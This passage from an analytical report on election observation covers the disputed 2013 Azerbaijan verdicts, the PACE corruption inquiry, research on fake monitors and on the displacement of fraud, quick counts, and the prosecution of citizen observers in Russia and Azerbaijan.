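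The leaders of the parliamentary delegations also criticised ODIHR. Pino Arlacchi, who led the European Parliament's delegation, spoke of its "so-called experts", according to *Disgraced*, a report by the European Stability Initiative, a think tank. Robert Walter, the British member who led PACE's delegation, complained that ODIHR's officials had refused to include any of the parliamentarians' observations. Michel Voisin, the French parliamentarian who coordinated the OSCE's own short-term observers, then endorsed the PACE and European Parliament conclusions, so the government could quote an OSCE representative against the OSCE.

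A press release from Baku on 11 October, PR Newswire's *International Monitors Declare Azerbaijan's Elections "Free, Fair and Transparent"* (2013), presented this verdict as if the monitors had agreed on it. Three days later, EPDE (2013) expressed serious concern about the parliamentarians' findings. In November, *Azerbaijani presidential election results praised at PACE Standing Committee session*, from the state news agency AZERTAC, reported that most of the PACE members who discussed Walter's report had praised it.

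### The 2018 corruption inquiry

Before the parliamentary election of 1 November 2015, Azerbaijan's government and ODIHR could not agree on the number of observers, and ODIHR cancelled its mission. PACE's leadership sent a delegation anyway, a decision that the Independent Investigation Body (2018) later examined.

PACE had set up this inquiry in April 2017, according to the Civic Solidarity Platform's *PACE Independent External Investigation Body released a report* (2018). A former president of the European Court of Human Rights chaired it (ESI, *Spring cleaning*). The main allegation was that members had taken bribes to vote down a 2013 report on political prisoners in Azerbaijan (Euronews, 2018).

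The inquiry's report, published on 22 April 2018, found that several current and former members had broken PACE's ethical rules in their activities concerning Azerbaijan. It also had "strong suspicions" that some former members had engaged in corruption, according to DW's *'Corruptive activities' at heart of Council of Europe* (2018). OC Media lists eight people whom the report accused of breaching the code of conduct. At least four of them belonged to PACE's 2013 mission: Walter, Pedro Agramunt of Spain, Tadeusz Iwiński of Poland and Agustín Conde of Spain. The investigators also looked into Walter's alleged conflict of interest in connection with that election.

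This does not prove that anyone paid for the 2013 statement, because members can breach the code of conduct without taking bribes and in ways unrelated to observing elections. The inquiry did find evidence of payment elsewhere. It found "substantial grounds" to believe that Luca Volontè, a former Italian member, had engaged in corrupt activity, and he faced criminal proceedings in Italy.

Another case involved observers themselves. According to media reports described in The Brussels Times' *Belgian politicians violated code of conduct when lobbying for Azerbaijan*, the Belgian politicians Alain Destexhe and Stef Goris founded an association in 2010 that was paid to deliver positive information about Azerbaijan's elections. Both men denied wrongdoing, but the inquiry concluded that they had broken the code of conduct.

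Legislators such as PACE members are attractive targets because, unlike ODIHR analysts, they can vote on resolutions about the country whose election they have just observed. A government can also change a delegation's verdict by winning over the few people who draft the delegation's statement, whereas a corrupt ODIHR analyst would have to explain away percentages compiled from many observers' forms.

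But the observers' being politicians did not decide their verdict in 2013, since the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's delegation also consisted of legislators and it joined ODIHR's critical statement. Working from the shared data of a joint mission seems to have mattered more. PACE's delegations went back to working within joint missions for Azerbaijan's elections of April 2018 and February 2020.

### Low-quality monitors

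An incumbent can also attack the observers. Özkaraca and Pratt recount that Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela called the European Union's observers "enemies" and spies after the 2021 local elections. But an incumbent has obvious reasons to reject criticism, whereas praise from another group of foreigners can look independent.

Ten organisations observed Azerbaijan's early parliamentary election of 9 February 2020. ODIHR, whose final report has 42 pages, concluded that restrictive laws and the political environment had "prevented genuine competition". The CIS, whose final report has ten pages, judged the election "competitive, open, free". GUAM, whose members are Azerbaijan, Georgia, Ukraine and Moldova, went further and announced that the election had met the OSCE's own standards.

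Outside the long-established democracies, low-quality monitors attended about 23 percent of national elections in 2000 and 39 percent in 2020. High-quality monitors observed a fairly stable number of elections over those years, and by 2020 both kinds attended about the same number.

These figures depend on how researchers classify monitors. They examined 1,067 national elections held between 2000 and 2020 and found 141 organisations that had observed at least one. They tested whether each organisation had endorsed the 2005 Declaration of Principles and whether it published proper reports. An organisation failed the reporting test if more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. This table combines the results of the two tests.

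| | Publishes proper reports | Reports mostly missing or very short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the Declaration | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Did not endorse it | 8 | 99 | 107 |

More than nine in ten of the groups that had not endorsed the Declaration failed the test on reports, so a missing signature is a good warning sign. A signature is weaker evidence, since 14 of the 34 endorsers also failed. Either test can give the wrong result for a group. An organisation that observes one election may never have heard of the Declaration, and some regional bodies write detailed reports that their member states won't let them release.

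The data only weakly support the idea that low-quality monitors multiplied because autocrats want someone to approve their elections. More democratic countries were less likely to host these monitors, but the relationship disappeared in some versions of the analysis, and partial democracies hosted them more often than the harshest autocracies did.

Ties to Russia predicted the presence of low-quality monitors more consistently. A country that exported nothing to Russia had an estimated 42 percent chance of hosting at least one, compared with 60 percent for a country that sent Russia a quarter of its exports. Russia has promoted such groups since the early 2000s, when ODIHR's criticism was feeding protests in neighbouring countries. One of them, CIS-EMO, is formally a non-governmental organisation founded in Nizhny Novgorod, Russia, but its reports are almost identical to those of the CIS.

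Members of authoritarian regional organisations were also more likely to host low-quality monitors. These bodies often encourage members to invite one another's observers, and leaders can learn at their meetings how well the practice works. The estimated chance of hosting such a monitor was 58 percent for countries whose partners in regional bodies were deeply authoritarian and 37 percent for those with democratic partners. The difference lost statistical significance when the researchers accounted for how many organisations a country shared with Russia, so the bodies that Russia belongs to may explain much of it.

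These are all correlations, and a government could trade with Russia and invite its observers for the same reason. Even with no exports to Russia, the estimated chance was 42 percent, so much of the demand for these monitors comes from other sources. One is habit, since countries that had hosted them before tended to do so again.

### Do conflicting verdicts protect the incumbent?

Some incumbents invite a mix of strict and lenient observers, hoping that favourable findings will offset criticism. The OSCE and the Council of Europe criticised Kazakhstan's 2004 parliamentary election, but the CIS approved it. The election commission's website quoted the CIS at length, along with the more favourable passages from the other two, and left out their criticism. No mass protests followed. The tactic failed in Peru in 2000 because all three missions there condemned the election. Protests followed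 and President Fujimori resigned. Daxecker and Schneider (2014), who describe both cases, found that governments with a record of flawed elections, or a heavy dependence on foreign aid, were more likely to invite such a mix.

Morrison and her colleagues tested how conflicting verdicts affect protest. They used 504 elections for national leaders held between 1990 and 2012 in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies. Their main analysis covers the 328 that had international observers. They used press reports to record whether each mission approved of the election, gave a mixed verdict or condemned it outright, and counted verdicts as conflicting only when at least one mission approved and another condemned. They also counted clashes, protests and similar confrontations over the following month. Their model predicts about 12 such events when two missions both condemned an election, and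 fewer than two when one condemned it and the other approved.

The effects in the model multiply. An outright condemnation is associated with about six times as many events (e^1.81 ≈ 6.1), and a conflicting approval reduces the number to about a tenth (e^−2.26 ≈ 0.10). Since 6.1 × 0.10 is about 0.6, a condemnation that another mission contradicts is followed by no more unrest than if no mission had condemned the election. In comparisons of elections within the same country, the approval had a smaller effect, reducing the number of events to about a fifth.

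A government that can arrange friendly observers may also be better at preventing protest by other means. The result held after the researchers controlled for election quality, earlier unrest, censorship and repression, but they could not measure everything such a government does. They also had few cases, since verdicts conflicted in 9 percent of the elections with several missions, or at most about 30 elections.

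A survey experiment in Turkey in December 2022 tested whether conflicting verdicts change people's minds. The 583 participants, recruited through Facebook, read about an imaginary presidential election that was decided by one percentage point and in which the loser alleged fraud. Some read that both the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States, a body of Turkic-speaking countries, had condemned the vote. Others read that one of the two, chosen at random, had condemned it and the other had approved it. Those who read about the disagreement were more likely to think the election free and fair, and less willing to support protests. The effect on support for threats and vandalism was in the same direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

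Only 14 percent of the participants supported President Erdoğan's party, although he won about 53 percent of the vote in 2018. The results therefore apply mainly to opposition supporters, who are the most likely to protest.

A more serious weakness of the experiment is that, in its imaginary election, one of two critics became a supporter. Incumbents usually cannot bring that about and can only add a friendly monitor to a critical one. Özkaraca and Pratt tested this more realistic choice in Kenya, and the friendly monitor did not improve citizens' opinion of the election. People in Turkey may have been reacting mainly to hearing one condemnation instead of two. If so, inviting a friendly group would protect an incumbent less than the Turkish results suggest, and strict observers would gain a good deal from publishing a joint verdict.

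### Election officials as observers

Some governments now invite foreign election officials, whose titles make them look like neutral professionals. In June 2026, EPDE's *When Election Officials Become Fake Observers* identified 29 current or former election officials who had praised elections in Russia, Belarus, Azerbaijan and Georgia between March 2024 and October 2025. The host typically invites them for a few days, takes them to official meetings and selected polling stations, and puts them in front of friendly media. They praise the equipment or the staff, and the media present this as approval of the whole election.

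Azerbaijan discredited observers' findings at its early parliamentary election of 1 September 2024, while Anar Mammadli, a prominent citizen observer, was in prison. The state news agency reported that Kameliya Neykova, who chairs Bulgaria's election commission, thought the election was conducted excellently and had noticed a high turnout. National turnout was 37 percent. She may have visited busy polling stations, but turnout at a few stations would not show turnout across the country.

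EPDE's evidence also has limits, because it comes largely from state media, which can cut quotations to suit the government. Baiba Veisa of Latvia's election commission, also on the list, told EPDE that she had described only the places she visited and that the missing context made her seem to endorse the entire election. Latvia's commission paid for her travel and Azerbaijan's paid for her accommodation. EPDE published her reply and stresses that being on the list does not show that an official's institution approved the visit. EPDE links each quotation to its source, but the governments it criticises can use its funding from the European Union and the German foreign ministry against it.

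In April 2026 more than 150 participants from 60 countries, by the organisers' count, attended a conference in Moscow that led to an International Association of Independent Electoral Experts. Several people involved had already appeared on missions that EPDE classes as fake. With a permanent association, governments would not have to find new observers for each election.

### Telling a serious monitor from an imitation

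EPDE judges observers by their independence, their methods and their openness about who invited and paid them. A reader can start more simply, by comparing what the observers did with what they concluded. An observer who visited five polling stations can describe only those five, so if she declares the whole election transparent, the reader should distrust that conclusion even if she is honest. The reader should also distrust a verdict issued before the polls close, because nobody has yet watched the count.

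Another sign of a credible group is a published report on how many observers it sent, how long they stayed and how they chose where to go. A fake group could copy this, but that would take work, and most low-quality monitors don't publish proper reports. The group's record is harder to fake. If it has observed many elections and never criticised a government that invited it, its approval conveys almost no information. A new group's approval deserves little weight until it has a record.

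None of this helps much with people who hear only a sentence on the evening news. Morrison and her colleagues cite research finding that few people in African countries could name particular observer missions and that many confused observers with election officials. Journalists and diplomats, however, have time to check a friendly verdict before repeating it.

A reputable name doesn't guarantee a reliable finding either. The European Parliament had endorsed the Declaration of Principles, but its delegation in Baku still called the election "free, fair and transparent." Readers had to go past the summary to the details in Walter's report, including the protocol that recorded 100 percent of the votes for the president.

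## Does observation reduce manipulation or move it elsewhere?

An incumbent who admits strict observers can still shift manipulation to whatever they do not watch. This displacement makes a good report hard to interpret, because officials may have stopped cheating or may have moved it to another village or an earlier month. Researchers have tried to find out which by comparing places and elections that had observers with those that did not.

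### Visited and unvisited polling stations in Armenia

Hyde compared the polling stations that observers had visited with the rest in Armenia's 2003 presidential election, which she could do because the election commission published the results of every station. She attributes most of the election-day fraud to the government of the incumbent, Robert Kocharian, who was seeking a second term. The day after the first round on 19 February, observers from the OSCE and the Council of Europe reported ballot-box stuffing. Their head of mission, Peter Eicher, also noted a "striking disparity" between turnout and the official results at some polling stations, according to CACI Analyst (2003).

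The comparison works only if the two groups were alike to begin with. ODIHR staff gave each team a list of stations, aiming to cover the whole country and keep the teams from overlapping. The staff told Hyde that they had used no other criteria. They knew little about the stations apart from their location.

In the first round, Kocharian averaged about 54 percent at the stations without observers and 48 percent at those with them. Officially he won 49.48 percent, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a runoff. Observers had visited 42 percent of the stations. If all stations were the same size and the whole gap was due to fraud that observers prevented, their visits lowered his national share by 0.42 × 5.9 ≈ 2.5 points. Under those assumptions, he would have won outright with about 52 percent if there had been no observers. Hyde concludes that the observers may have caused the runoff.

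The gap was smaller in the runoff on 5 March, at about 2 points. But stations that observers had visited in the first round gave Kocharian about 4 points less in the second round as well, perhaps because officials there expected the observers back. Of the stations visited in the second round, 58 percent had also been visited in the first, compared with 34 percent of the others. That difference alone would produce a gap of about 0.24 × 4 ≈ 1 point, so the second-round visits themselves may account for only half of the 2-point gap.

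ODIHR did not randomize its lists of stations, and the lists were unbalanced by region. Observers reached 70 percent of the stations in Yerevan, the capital, but only 26 percent in the region of Shirak. Hyde attributes this mainly to the larger number of voters per station in Yerevan, and the first-round gap did not change when she controlled for whether a station was urban. But that control grouped Yerevan with other towns. If Kocharian was simply less popular in the capital than elsewhere, that would explain some of the gap and its persistence in the second round.

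Observers can also change the vote without preventing any fraud. In Indonesia's 2004 presidential runoff, Hyde worked with the Carter Center to assign observers to villages at random. Few people expected fraud on election day, and the incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, lost and left office peacefully. Yet she received about 6.5 percent more votes in the villages on the observers' lists. Since the teams reached only about one in five of those villages, Hyde estimates that a visit increased Megawati's vote by about 32 percent. Hyde suggests that some stations without observers closed early, before less enthusiastic voters had arrived, and that these voters were more likely to support Megawati. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

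Neither study could detect displacement, and any displacement would make observers look more effective than they were. Suppose officials plan to add 100 false votes at each of ten stations and observers visit five of them. If the officials add none at those five, the total falls from 1,000 false votes to 500, and the gap between the two groups is 100 votes per station. If they instead move those votes to the other five, the total stays at 1,000 and the gap grows to 200. In Armenia, the observers' routes were secret, so this was difficult to plan in advance, but officials could still have added the missing votes at stations that reported late.

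### Registering voters in the next village

*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (Ichino and Schündeln 2012) reports an experiment designed to measure displacement during voter registration in Ghana in August 2008. A party that plans to add votes needs extra names on the register, because a polling station that records more votes than registered voters attracts attention. Ghana had no national identity card, so people could easily register in several places, and the parties drove supporters to registration centres. The Electoral Commission expected about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly two million. Some of the excess was people who had lost their voter cards and registered again by mistake.

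The researchers worked with a coalition of Ghanaian civil society groups that fields citizen observers. They grouped 39 constituencies by the results of the previous parliamentary election and, within each group, randomly chose one constituency in three to receive observers. In those 13 constituencies, they sent observers to about a quarter of the electoral areas, also chosen at random. This let them compare unobserved areas near an observer with areas in constituencies that had no observers.

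Between 2004 and 2008 the register grew by an average of about 26 percent per area. The table gives the estimated difference in growth compared with an area in a constituency without observers.

| Observer in this area? | Observer in another area within 5 km? | Difference in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −7.6 |
| Yes | Yes, in one | −5.9 |
| No | No | −4.1 |
| No | Yes, in one | −1.4 |

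Observers seem to have reduced padding most where they were stationed, and to have discouraged it in the rest of the constituency too. But unobserved areas close to observed ones lost much of this benefit, most likely because party agents who found an observer at one centre drove their passengers to the next. This displacement was larger over shorter distances, which is consistent with agents trying to save time and fuel.

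Observers still reduced registrations overall, by an estimated 4,600 in the 13 constituencies. Ichino and Schündeln calculate that the same coverage across Ghana would have reduced registrations by about 87,000, in a year when fewer than 50,000 votes decided the presidency. They warn that the 13 constituencies were not representative of the country. Both main parties also brought people to register, so the 87,000 would not all have been votes for one side.

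The study's weakness is that a plain comparison shows almost no effect. Registration grew by 1.6 points less in areas with observers than in others in the same constituencies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The larger effects appear only when the model accounts for observers in neighbouring areas. Ichino and Schündeln argue that displacement hides the effect in the plain comparison, and this is the pattern we would expect if they are right. Their results hold at several other distances, and a test that repeated the random draw 10,000 times found a 3 percent probability of results this strong if observers had no effect at all. The finding is fairly convincing, but it depends more on the choice of model than an experiment usually does.

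Later research in Ghana suggests that whether parties move fraud or violence depends on how they are organised locally. *Electoral Fraud or Violence* (Asunka, Brierley and colleagues, 2017) studied the 2012 election and found that observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations where they were posted. In areas where one party dominated, its local network moved fraud to stations without observers, while in competitive areas activists moved violence, which takes less organisation. *Election Observers and Electoral Fraud*, a paper on the same election, used the random assignment of more than 1,000 citizen observers and found that they made a station about 60 percent less likely to record more votes than it had registered voters.

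### Manipulation before election day

*Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012), by Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno, examined 944 elections held around the world between 1990 and 2007. It found that monitoring by high-quality observers was followed by declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Are election observers obsolete?* (2012). Simpser and Donno argue that observers make fraud at polling stations riskier, so incumbents put pressure on the media and state institutions earlier, when observers are less likely to criticise them. An incumbent who controls the television news and can threaten civil servants with dismissal may not need to stuff ballot boxes. This pressure can do more lasting damage than ballot stuffing, because courts and newspapers that the government has brought under control don't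 recover as soon as the election is over.

A simple correlation could also mean that strict observers go to countries where government is already getting worse. Simpser and Donno addressed this by using the rate of monitoring in the surrounding region, a method that Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino (2018) later adapted in *Tying Incumbents' Hands*. A government is more likely to invite observers if its neighbours do, whatever it plans for its own courts and newspapers, so researchers can use the regional rate to separate the effect of observers from the incumbent's intentions. But this assumes that the regional rate affects governance only through observers. The method fails if something else, such as a regional economic crisis or the growing influence of an authoritarian neighbour, changes both monitoring and governance. The study also measures what happened after elections, so the claim that pressure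 before the vote caused the decline is an inference.

Incumbents can also spend public money to win votes, by raising pensions or state salaries shortly before an election. Hyde and O'Mahony (2010), in *International Scrutiny and Pre-Electoral Fiscal Manipulation in Developing Countries*, argue that international observers give governments a reason to do this, since it is usually legal and observers cannot see it at a polling station. This effect is hard to prove because an incumbent in a close race has reason both to spend more and to invite observers who will vouch for the result. The spending may also help voters who need the money, so it is less clearly manipulation than forging a ballot.

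Armenia is the standard example of a government that changed its methods. After observers condemned it in 2003, the next election was the parliamentary one of 2007. According to Wilson Quarterly, Kocharian and his allies encouraged biased media coverage and pressured government employees to campaign for them. Parties loyal to him won, and this time observers judged the election favourably.

This fits displacement, but other explanations are possible. ODIHR's report on the 2003 election, which Hyde quotes, lists media bias and the abuse of state resources among the problems of the two previous presidential elections. The methods of 2007 were therefore old ones, and the government may have kept them while cutting back on ballot stuffing, which observers found easiest to condemn. Kocharian also had less reason to risk fraud in 2007, because his own office was not on the ballot, as it had been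 in 2003. If the voting was cleaner, Armenians gained something, even though the campaign remained unfair.

Foreign governments encouraged this kind of adjustment by reacting mainly to fraud on election day. Simpser and Donno point to Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, when the authorities cracked down on independent media and someone poisoned the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko. The United States and the European Union condemned the election only after evidence emerged that officials had falsified votes.

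### Do observers make elections fairer overall?

Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino argue that observers constrain incumbents, who may give up cheating, cheat less, or spend money and effort on hiding it, all of which should help the opposition. They tested this on 580 elections in 108 countries between 1976 and 2009, leaving out long-established democracies. In autocracies, incumbents finished about 50 points ahead of the largest opposition party without observers and 28 points ahead with them. In democracies, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

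Some of this difference probably arises because an autocrat who is loosening control may invite observers and allow a real opposition campaign in the same year, for the same reasons. Comparing each country with itself over time, as Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino do, does not solve this problem. They also used the regional rate of monitoring and the end of the Cold War to predict who would invite observers, which put the effect in autocracies at 63 to 67 points. That would turn an average lead of 50 points into a defeat by 13 or more, which is not believable. When they instead matched observed elections with similar unobserved ones, the effect was about 22 points. This is close to their main result, but matching cannot account for an autocrat's unrecorded intentions.

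The evidence that observers help the opposition win power is weaker. The estimated increase in the probability of an opposition victory was 13 percentage points in autocracies and 15 in democracies, so it is hard to see why the paper describes this as an effect found only in autocracies. In the matched comparison, the figure for autocracies fell to 7 points and was no longer statistically significant. In Togo, the ruling party's vote share fell from 96.5 percent in 1993 to less than 60 percent in some later elections, but the party remained in office. Observers attended all of these elections, including the one in 1993, so their presence alone cannot explain the decline.

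Kelley's *Monitoring Democracy* (2012) also supports the idea that observers can improve elections, and Asunka and colleagues cite it with several other studies that find less fraud where observers are present. In Kelley's data, which Roussias and Ruiz-Rufino combine with their own, about 70 percent of observed elections in democracies were of acceptable quality, compared with about 50 percent in autocracies, so autocracies have more room for improvement.

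These findings are compatible with Simpser and Donno's, because an incumbent can lose votes and still damage the courts. If observers make ballot stuffing too risky, his lead may shrink from 50 points to 28, and he may put more pressure on judges and editors because he is less safe. On the available evidence, observers most clearly reduce fraud when it happens at polling stations and officials cannot predict which stations observers will visit. Fraud is more likely to move to unobserved stations nearby when a party has the people and vehicles to reach them. Manipulation is more likely to move to earlier months when the incumbent already controls the media or the civil service, and when foreign governments punish only what happens on election day.

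On balance, observation probably improves voting and counting modestly. Whether it improves the election as a whole is much less certain, because a fall in false votes is easier to measure than the harm done by a television channel controlled by the incumbent.

### What observers changed

In 1966, election observers were already worried that officials could change the totals out of sight after the count. A way to detect this came from the Philippines, where people expected President Ferdinand Marcos to falsify the totals of the 1986 election. A citizen group planned to record the count at every polling station, but staff from the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation, suggested using a random sample, which would be much faster. The result helped to show that Marcos had lost.

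In a quick count, observers estimate the national result from the results at a random sample of polling stations. If they sample 1,000 stations and the standard deviation of a candidate's share across stations is 20 percentage points, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 20 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 1.2 points. If the official result differs from the estimate by five points, someone has probably changed the totals. However, a quick count cannot detect votes that officials added before the count or that a party bought, because those votes are already included in the station results.

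Hyde describes the contest between observers and incumbents as an arms race in which each improvement in observation leads to new ways of cheating. The table's middle column is based on her list of observers' responses, and the last column gives a remaining gap for each.

| Manipulation | What observers added | What can still escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Changing totals after the count | Quick counts | False ballots already in the box |
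| Cheating in remote areas | More short-term observers in the countryside | Stations that no team visits |
| Biased news | Media monitoring | How many votes the bias changed |
| Campaigning with state money and staff | Long-term observers, common by 1995 | Threats that nobody reports, and spending that is legal |
| Padding the voter register | Audits of the register | False details that officials have no means of checking |

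The new methods reveal more manipulation, but they don't guarantee that anyone will be punished for it. An observer who sees a stuffed ballot box can say that officials broke the law, but a government can more easily explain away biased news coverage. Simpser and Donno suggest a public rating of incumbents' democratic record that would affect their careers after they leave office. The rating would cover the years between elections as well as the vote, but it would have little influence on a leader who never intends to leave.

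Ichino and Schündeln recommend placing observers more densely where displacement is likely and sending more of them to registration and other early stages. Both measures require many people. In Armenia, the OSCE had 233 observers for more than 1,700 polling stations, and they left more than half of the stations unvisited in the first round. The 2012 experiment in Ghana used over 1,000 observers, all domestic.

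## What happens to citizens who observe their own country's elections?

Ghanaian groups could put more than 1,000 observers into polling stations in 2012 because the observers already lived in Ghana and needed no visas or interpreters. The Copenhagen Document recognises domestic observers alongside foreign ones, but the risks they run are very different. A foreign observer who annoys the government goes home and may not get a visa next time, while a citizen observer, who belongs to a domestic non-partisan group, stays within reach of that government's police, tax inspectors and courts.

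### What citizen observers can do

Citizen observers understand what an official mutters to a voter, and they often know who in the village depends on the mayor for work. They can check the voter register a year before the election and follow complaints through the courts long after a foreign mission has left.

Citizen observers can also run a parallel vote count, in which they collect results at polling stations and add them up independently of the election commission. One way is to photograph as many signed result sheets as possible and compare each with the figure the commission publishes for that station. If the sheet records 300 votes for the incumbent and the commission publishes 600, someone changed the result after the count, and the observers know which station was affected. The other way is a quick count, which uses results from a random sample of stations.

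Foreign missions are too small to run a precise quick count, which estimates the result from a random sample of polling stations. Observers in Hungary watched the count at 122 stations in 2026. Even if those stations had been chosen at random, the estimate would have had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, roughly three times that of a sample of 1,000 stations. A sample that size needs at least 1,000 people who stay until the count ends.

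A parallel count is also vulnerable to officials who turn observers away. Suppose officials bar observers from one in ten sampled stations, and the official results give the incumbent 90 percent at those stations and 50 percent everywhere else. The observers will estimate 50 percent, while the official total will be 54 percent (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 90). The gap could come from fraud at those stations or from the incumbent's real popularity there, and the observers cannot tell which. They can still publish a list of the stations that turned them away.

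International missions rely on citizen observer groups for much of what they know before they arrive. In Budapest in December 2025, ODIHR's advisers heard complaints from civil society groups, among others, and its observers later tried to check their concerns. An incumbent who silences such groups therefore also weakens any foreign mission he admits, and attracts less attention than he would by refusing ODIHR. Where a government refuses foreign observers, as Russia has, citizen groups may be the only independent witnesses.

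### How a foreign-agent law works

A foreign-agent law labels and burdens groups or people who receive foreign money or whom the government considers to be under foreign influence. Russia passed its law in July 2012. It applied to non-commercial organisations that received money from abroad and engaged in "political activity". The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022) sets out what followed for a group on the register:

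- **Label.** The group had to mark everything it published as coming from a foreign agent.
- **Reports.** Each year it owed the Justice Ministry two reports on its activities, four on its spending and an audit. Other groups reported once a year.
- **Inspections.** The ministry inspected it at least once a year.
- **Fines.** Failing to register or to use the label cost an organisation between 300,000 and 500,000 roubles, at most about €12,450 at the 2012 exchange rate.
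- **Prison.** Anyone who maliciously avoided filing the registration documents faced up to two years, and from December 2020 up to five.

Two amendments to the law targeted election observers. In November 2014 parliament barred groups on the register from monitoring elections, except as "foreign (international)" observers. In 2016 it added observing an election to the list of political activities. A Russian group that took a foreign grant and observed an election could then be designated a foreign agent for doing so and barred from observing again.

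The foreign agent label later spread to media organisations and then to individuals. Caucasian Knot, a regional news site, has to open its articles with a notice in capital letters that a foreign agent produced them. A court ordered the opposition politician Lev Shlosberg to do 420 hours of compulsory labour for posting five videos without the notice, according to Human Rights Watch's *Pro-Peace Politician Jailed in Russia* (2026). He was under house arrest at the time.

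Georgia's 2024 law covered non-profit groups and media that received more than a fifth of their income from abroad. It was broader than Russia's in that it applied whether or not they did anything political, although it did not cover a group with a small foreign grant. A second law in 2025, which the government presented as a copy of the American Foreign Agents Registration Act, also covered individuals and added prison terms. Russia had taken several years to extend its law from organisations to individuals. The Venice Commission has criticised both countries' laws.

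### Golos

Golos, a Russian election monitoring group, started in 2000. It first angered the authorities by publishing evidence of fraud in the 2011 parliamentary election, which set off opposition protests, according to L'Orient Today's *Independent Russian election monitoring group announces its closure after jailing of chairman*. The authorities denied the fraud. Parliament passed the foreign-agent law in 2012. Golos was probably one reason for the law, but it also affected environmental and heritage groups that had nothing to do with elections.

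By then Golos was several organisations. Golos (2022) lists an association, a regional organisation, a foundation and a fund in the Volga region, all of which the state had classed as foreign agents. Many groups with this status closed because they could not pay the fines or wanted to avoid new ones. Golos continued as a nationwide movement, which the state also classed as a foreign agent. It described the 2024 presidential election as the most fraudulent in the country's history and was still working in early 2025.

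The authorities ended it with a different law, which lets Russia declare a foreign organisation "undesirable" and prosecute people for working with it. In 2021 they applied this law to the European Network of Election Monitoring Organizations (ENEMO), a Montenegro-based network of observer groups from formerly communist countries. In August 2023 police arrested Grigory Melkonyants, the co-chair of Golos, for allegedly working with ENEMO. He pleaded not guilty, and Golos said it had not been connected with the network since 2021, as Digi24's *Liderul singurului observator electoral independent din Rusia a fost condamnat* reported. On 14 May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced him to five years in a penal colony.

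The court's reasoning did more damage to the movement than the loss of its co-chair. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian voter rights organisation Golos to shut its doors* (2025) reports that Golos believed the verdict "effectively equated" it with ENEMO. That would make anyone who took part in Golos a participant in an undesirable organisation. Meduza quoted the group's warning that even people who had only asked it for legal advice risked prosecution. Golos closed on 8 July 2025, along with its regional branches and its online map of election violations.

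The group kept working for over a decade under the foreign-agent law, which made its work more expensive and less respectable. Criminal liability ended that work within two months of the verdict. An organisation can raise money for a fine, but it cannot easily ask volunteers to risk prison for spending a day in a polling station.

### Anar Mammadli

Azerbaijan reached a similar result without a label. According to Amnesty International, the authorities refuse to register many independent groups, and prosecutors then treat the other ways these groups find to operate as tax and currency offences. In such a case, the group may well have done some of what it is accused of, because the state left it no lawful way to receive a grant.

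Anar Mammadli heads the Election Monitoring and Democracy Studies Centre, which has observed Azerbaijan's elections since 2001. Police arrested him in December 2013, two months after the presidential election that PACE's delegation had called free and fair. Prosecutors charged him with tax evasion, illegal business activity and misusing his organisation to falsify election results, according to Radio Azadliq's *Appeal Court In Baku ruled to keep Mammadli In Jail*. In May 2014 a court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison, and his colleague Bashir Suleymanli to three and a half. President Aliyev pardoned Mammadli in 2016.

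Mammadli had also complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Courts rarely make findings about a government's motives, but in *Mammadli v. Azerbaijan* (April 2018) the judges found that the actual purpose of his arrest and detention "had been to silence and punish him" for his election monitoring.

The judgment should have led Azerbaijan to clear his record, but the conviction stood. The European Implementation Network's *Restriction to rights to fair elections in Azerbaijan* records a complaint by a lawyer from his centre that he had received no compensation and still could not stand for election. In September 2019 the government passed the case to the Supreme Court for review, but seven years later his lawyers were still asking for the conviction to be overturned.

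On 7 April 2024 Mammadli's centre published a critical report on Azerbaijan's February presidential election, and on 29 April police arrested him again. He was first charged with conspiring to smuggle money into the country, which carries up to eight years in prison. In May 2025 prosecutors added charges of money laundering, tax evasion, illegal business activity and forgery. According to Caucasian Knot, Mammadli told the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers that Azerbaijan's failure to carry out the 2018 judgment had made these heavier charges possible.

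On 7 September 2026 a Baku court sentenced him to 13 years, more than twice his first sentence. His lawyers give the term as 13 years and three months. His co-defendant, the journalist Anar Abdullayev, received 12 years. The court had repeatedly refused to let the defence question key witnesses in open court or examine the prosecution's evidence, according to Human Rights Watch's *Azerbaijani Election Monitor Sentenced After Unfair Trial* (2026).

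Matthews (2026), in *Anar Mammadli's imprisonment is unlawful, politically motivated and in clear retaliation*, calls the conviction retaliation for Mammadli's work as a human rights defender and election monitor. He writes for the legal centre that represents Mammadli, so this is one side's account. The European Court's finding covers only the first arrest. But the second arrest followed the same pattern, coming 22 days after a critical report and with similar charges, and the refusal to test the evidence makes the official version hard to believe.

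Dosh's *In Azerbaijan, the court rejected Anar Mammadli's complaint* reports that the police seized Mammadli's phones and computers and obtained information about who worked with him. An observer group's files also contain the names of many people who described pressure in confidence.

### Are the laws about transparency?

Governments defend these measures as transparency or self-defence. Russian courts dissolved Memorial, the country's best-known human rights organisation, in December 2021 on the grounds that it had hidden its foreign-agent status and so violated citizens' right to reliable information about its work. The Kremlin does not comment on individual cases, but argues that Russia must uphold its laws and protect itself from subversion. In Azerbaijan, the head of the presidential administration accused groups, apparently including Mammadli's, of using large foreign grants to organise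 "anti-Azerbaijani campaigns". The European Court of Human Rights reproduced the remark in *Aliyev v. Azerbaijan* (2018).

Part of this is reasonable, because voters are entitled to know who pays the people judging their election. The Declaration of Principles requires international missions to disclose their funding for the same reason. An observer group that hid a large foreign government grant would deserve suspicion.

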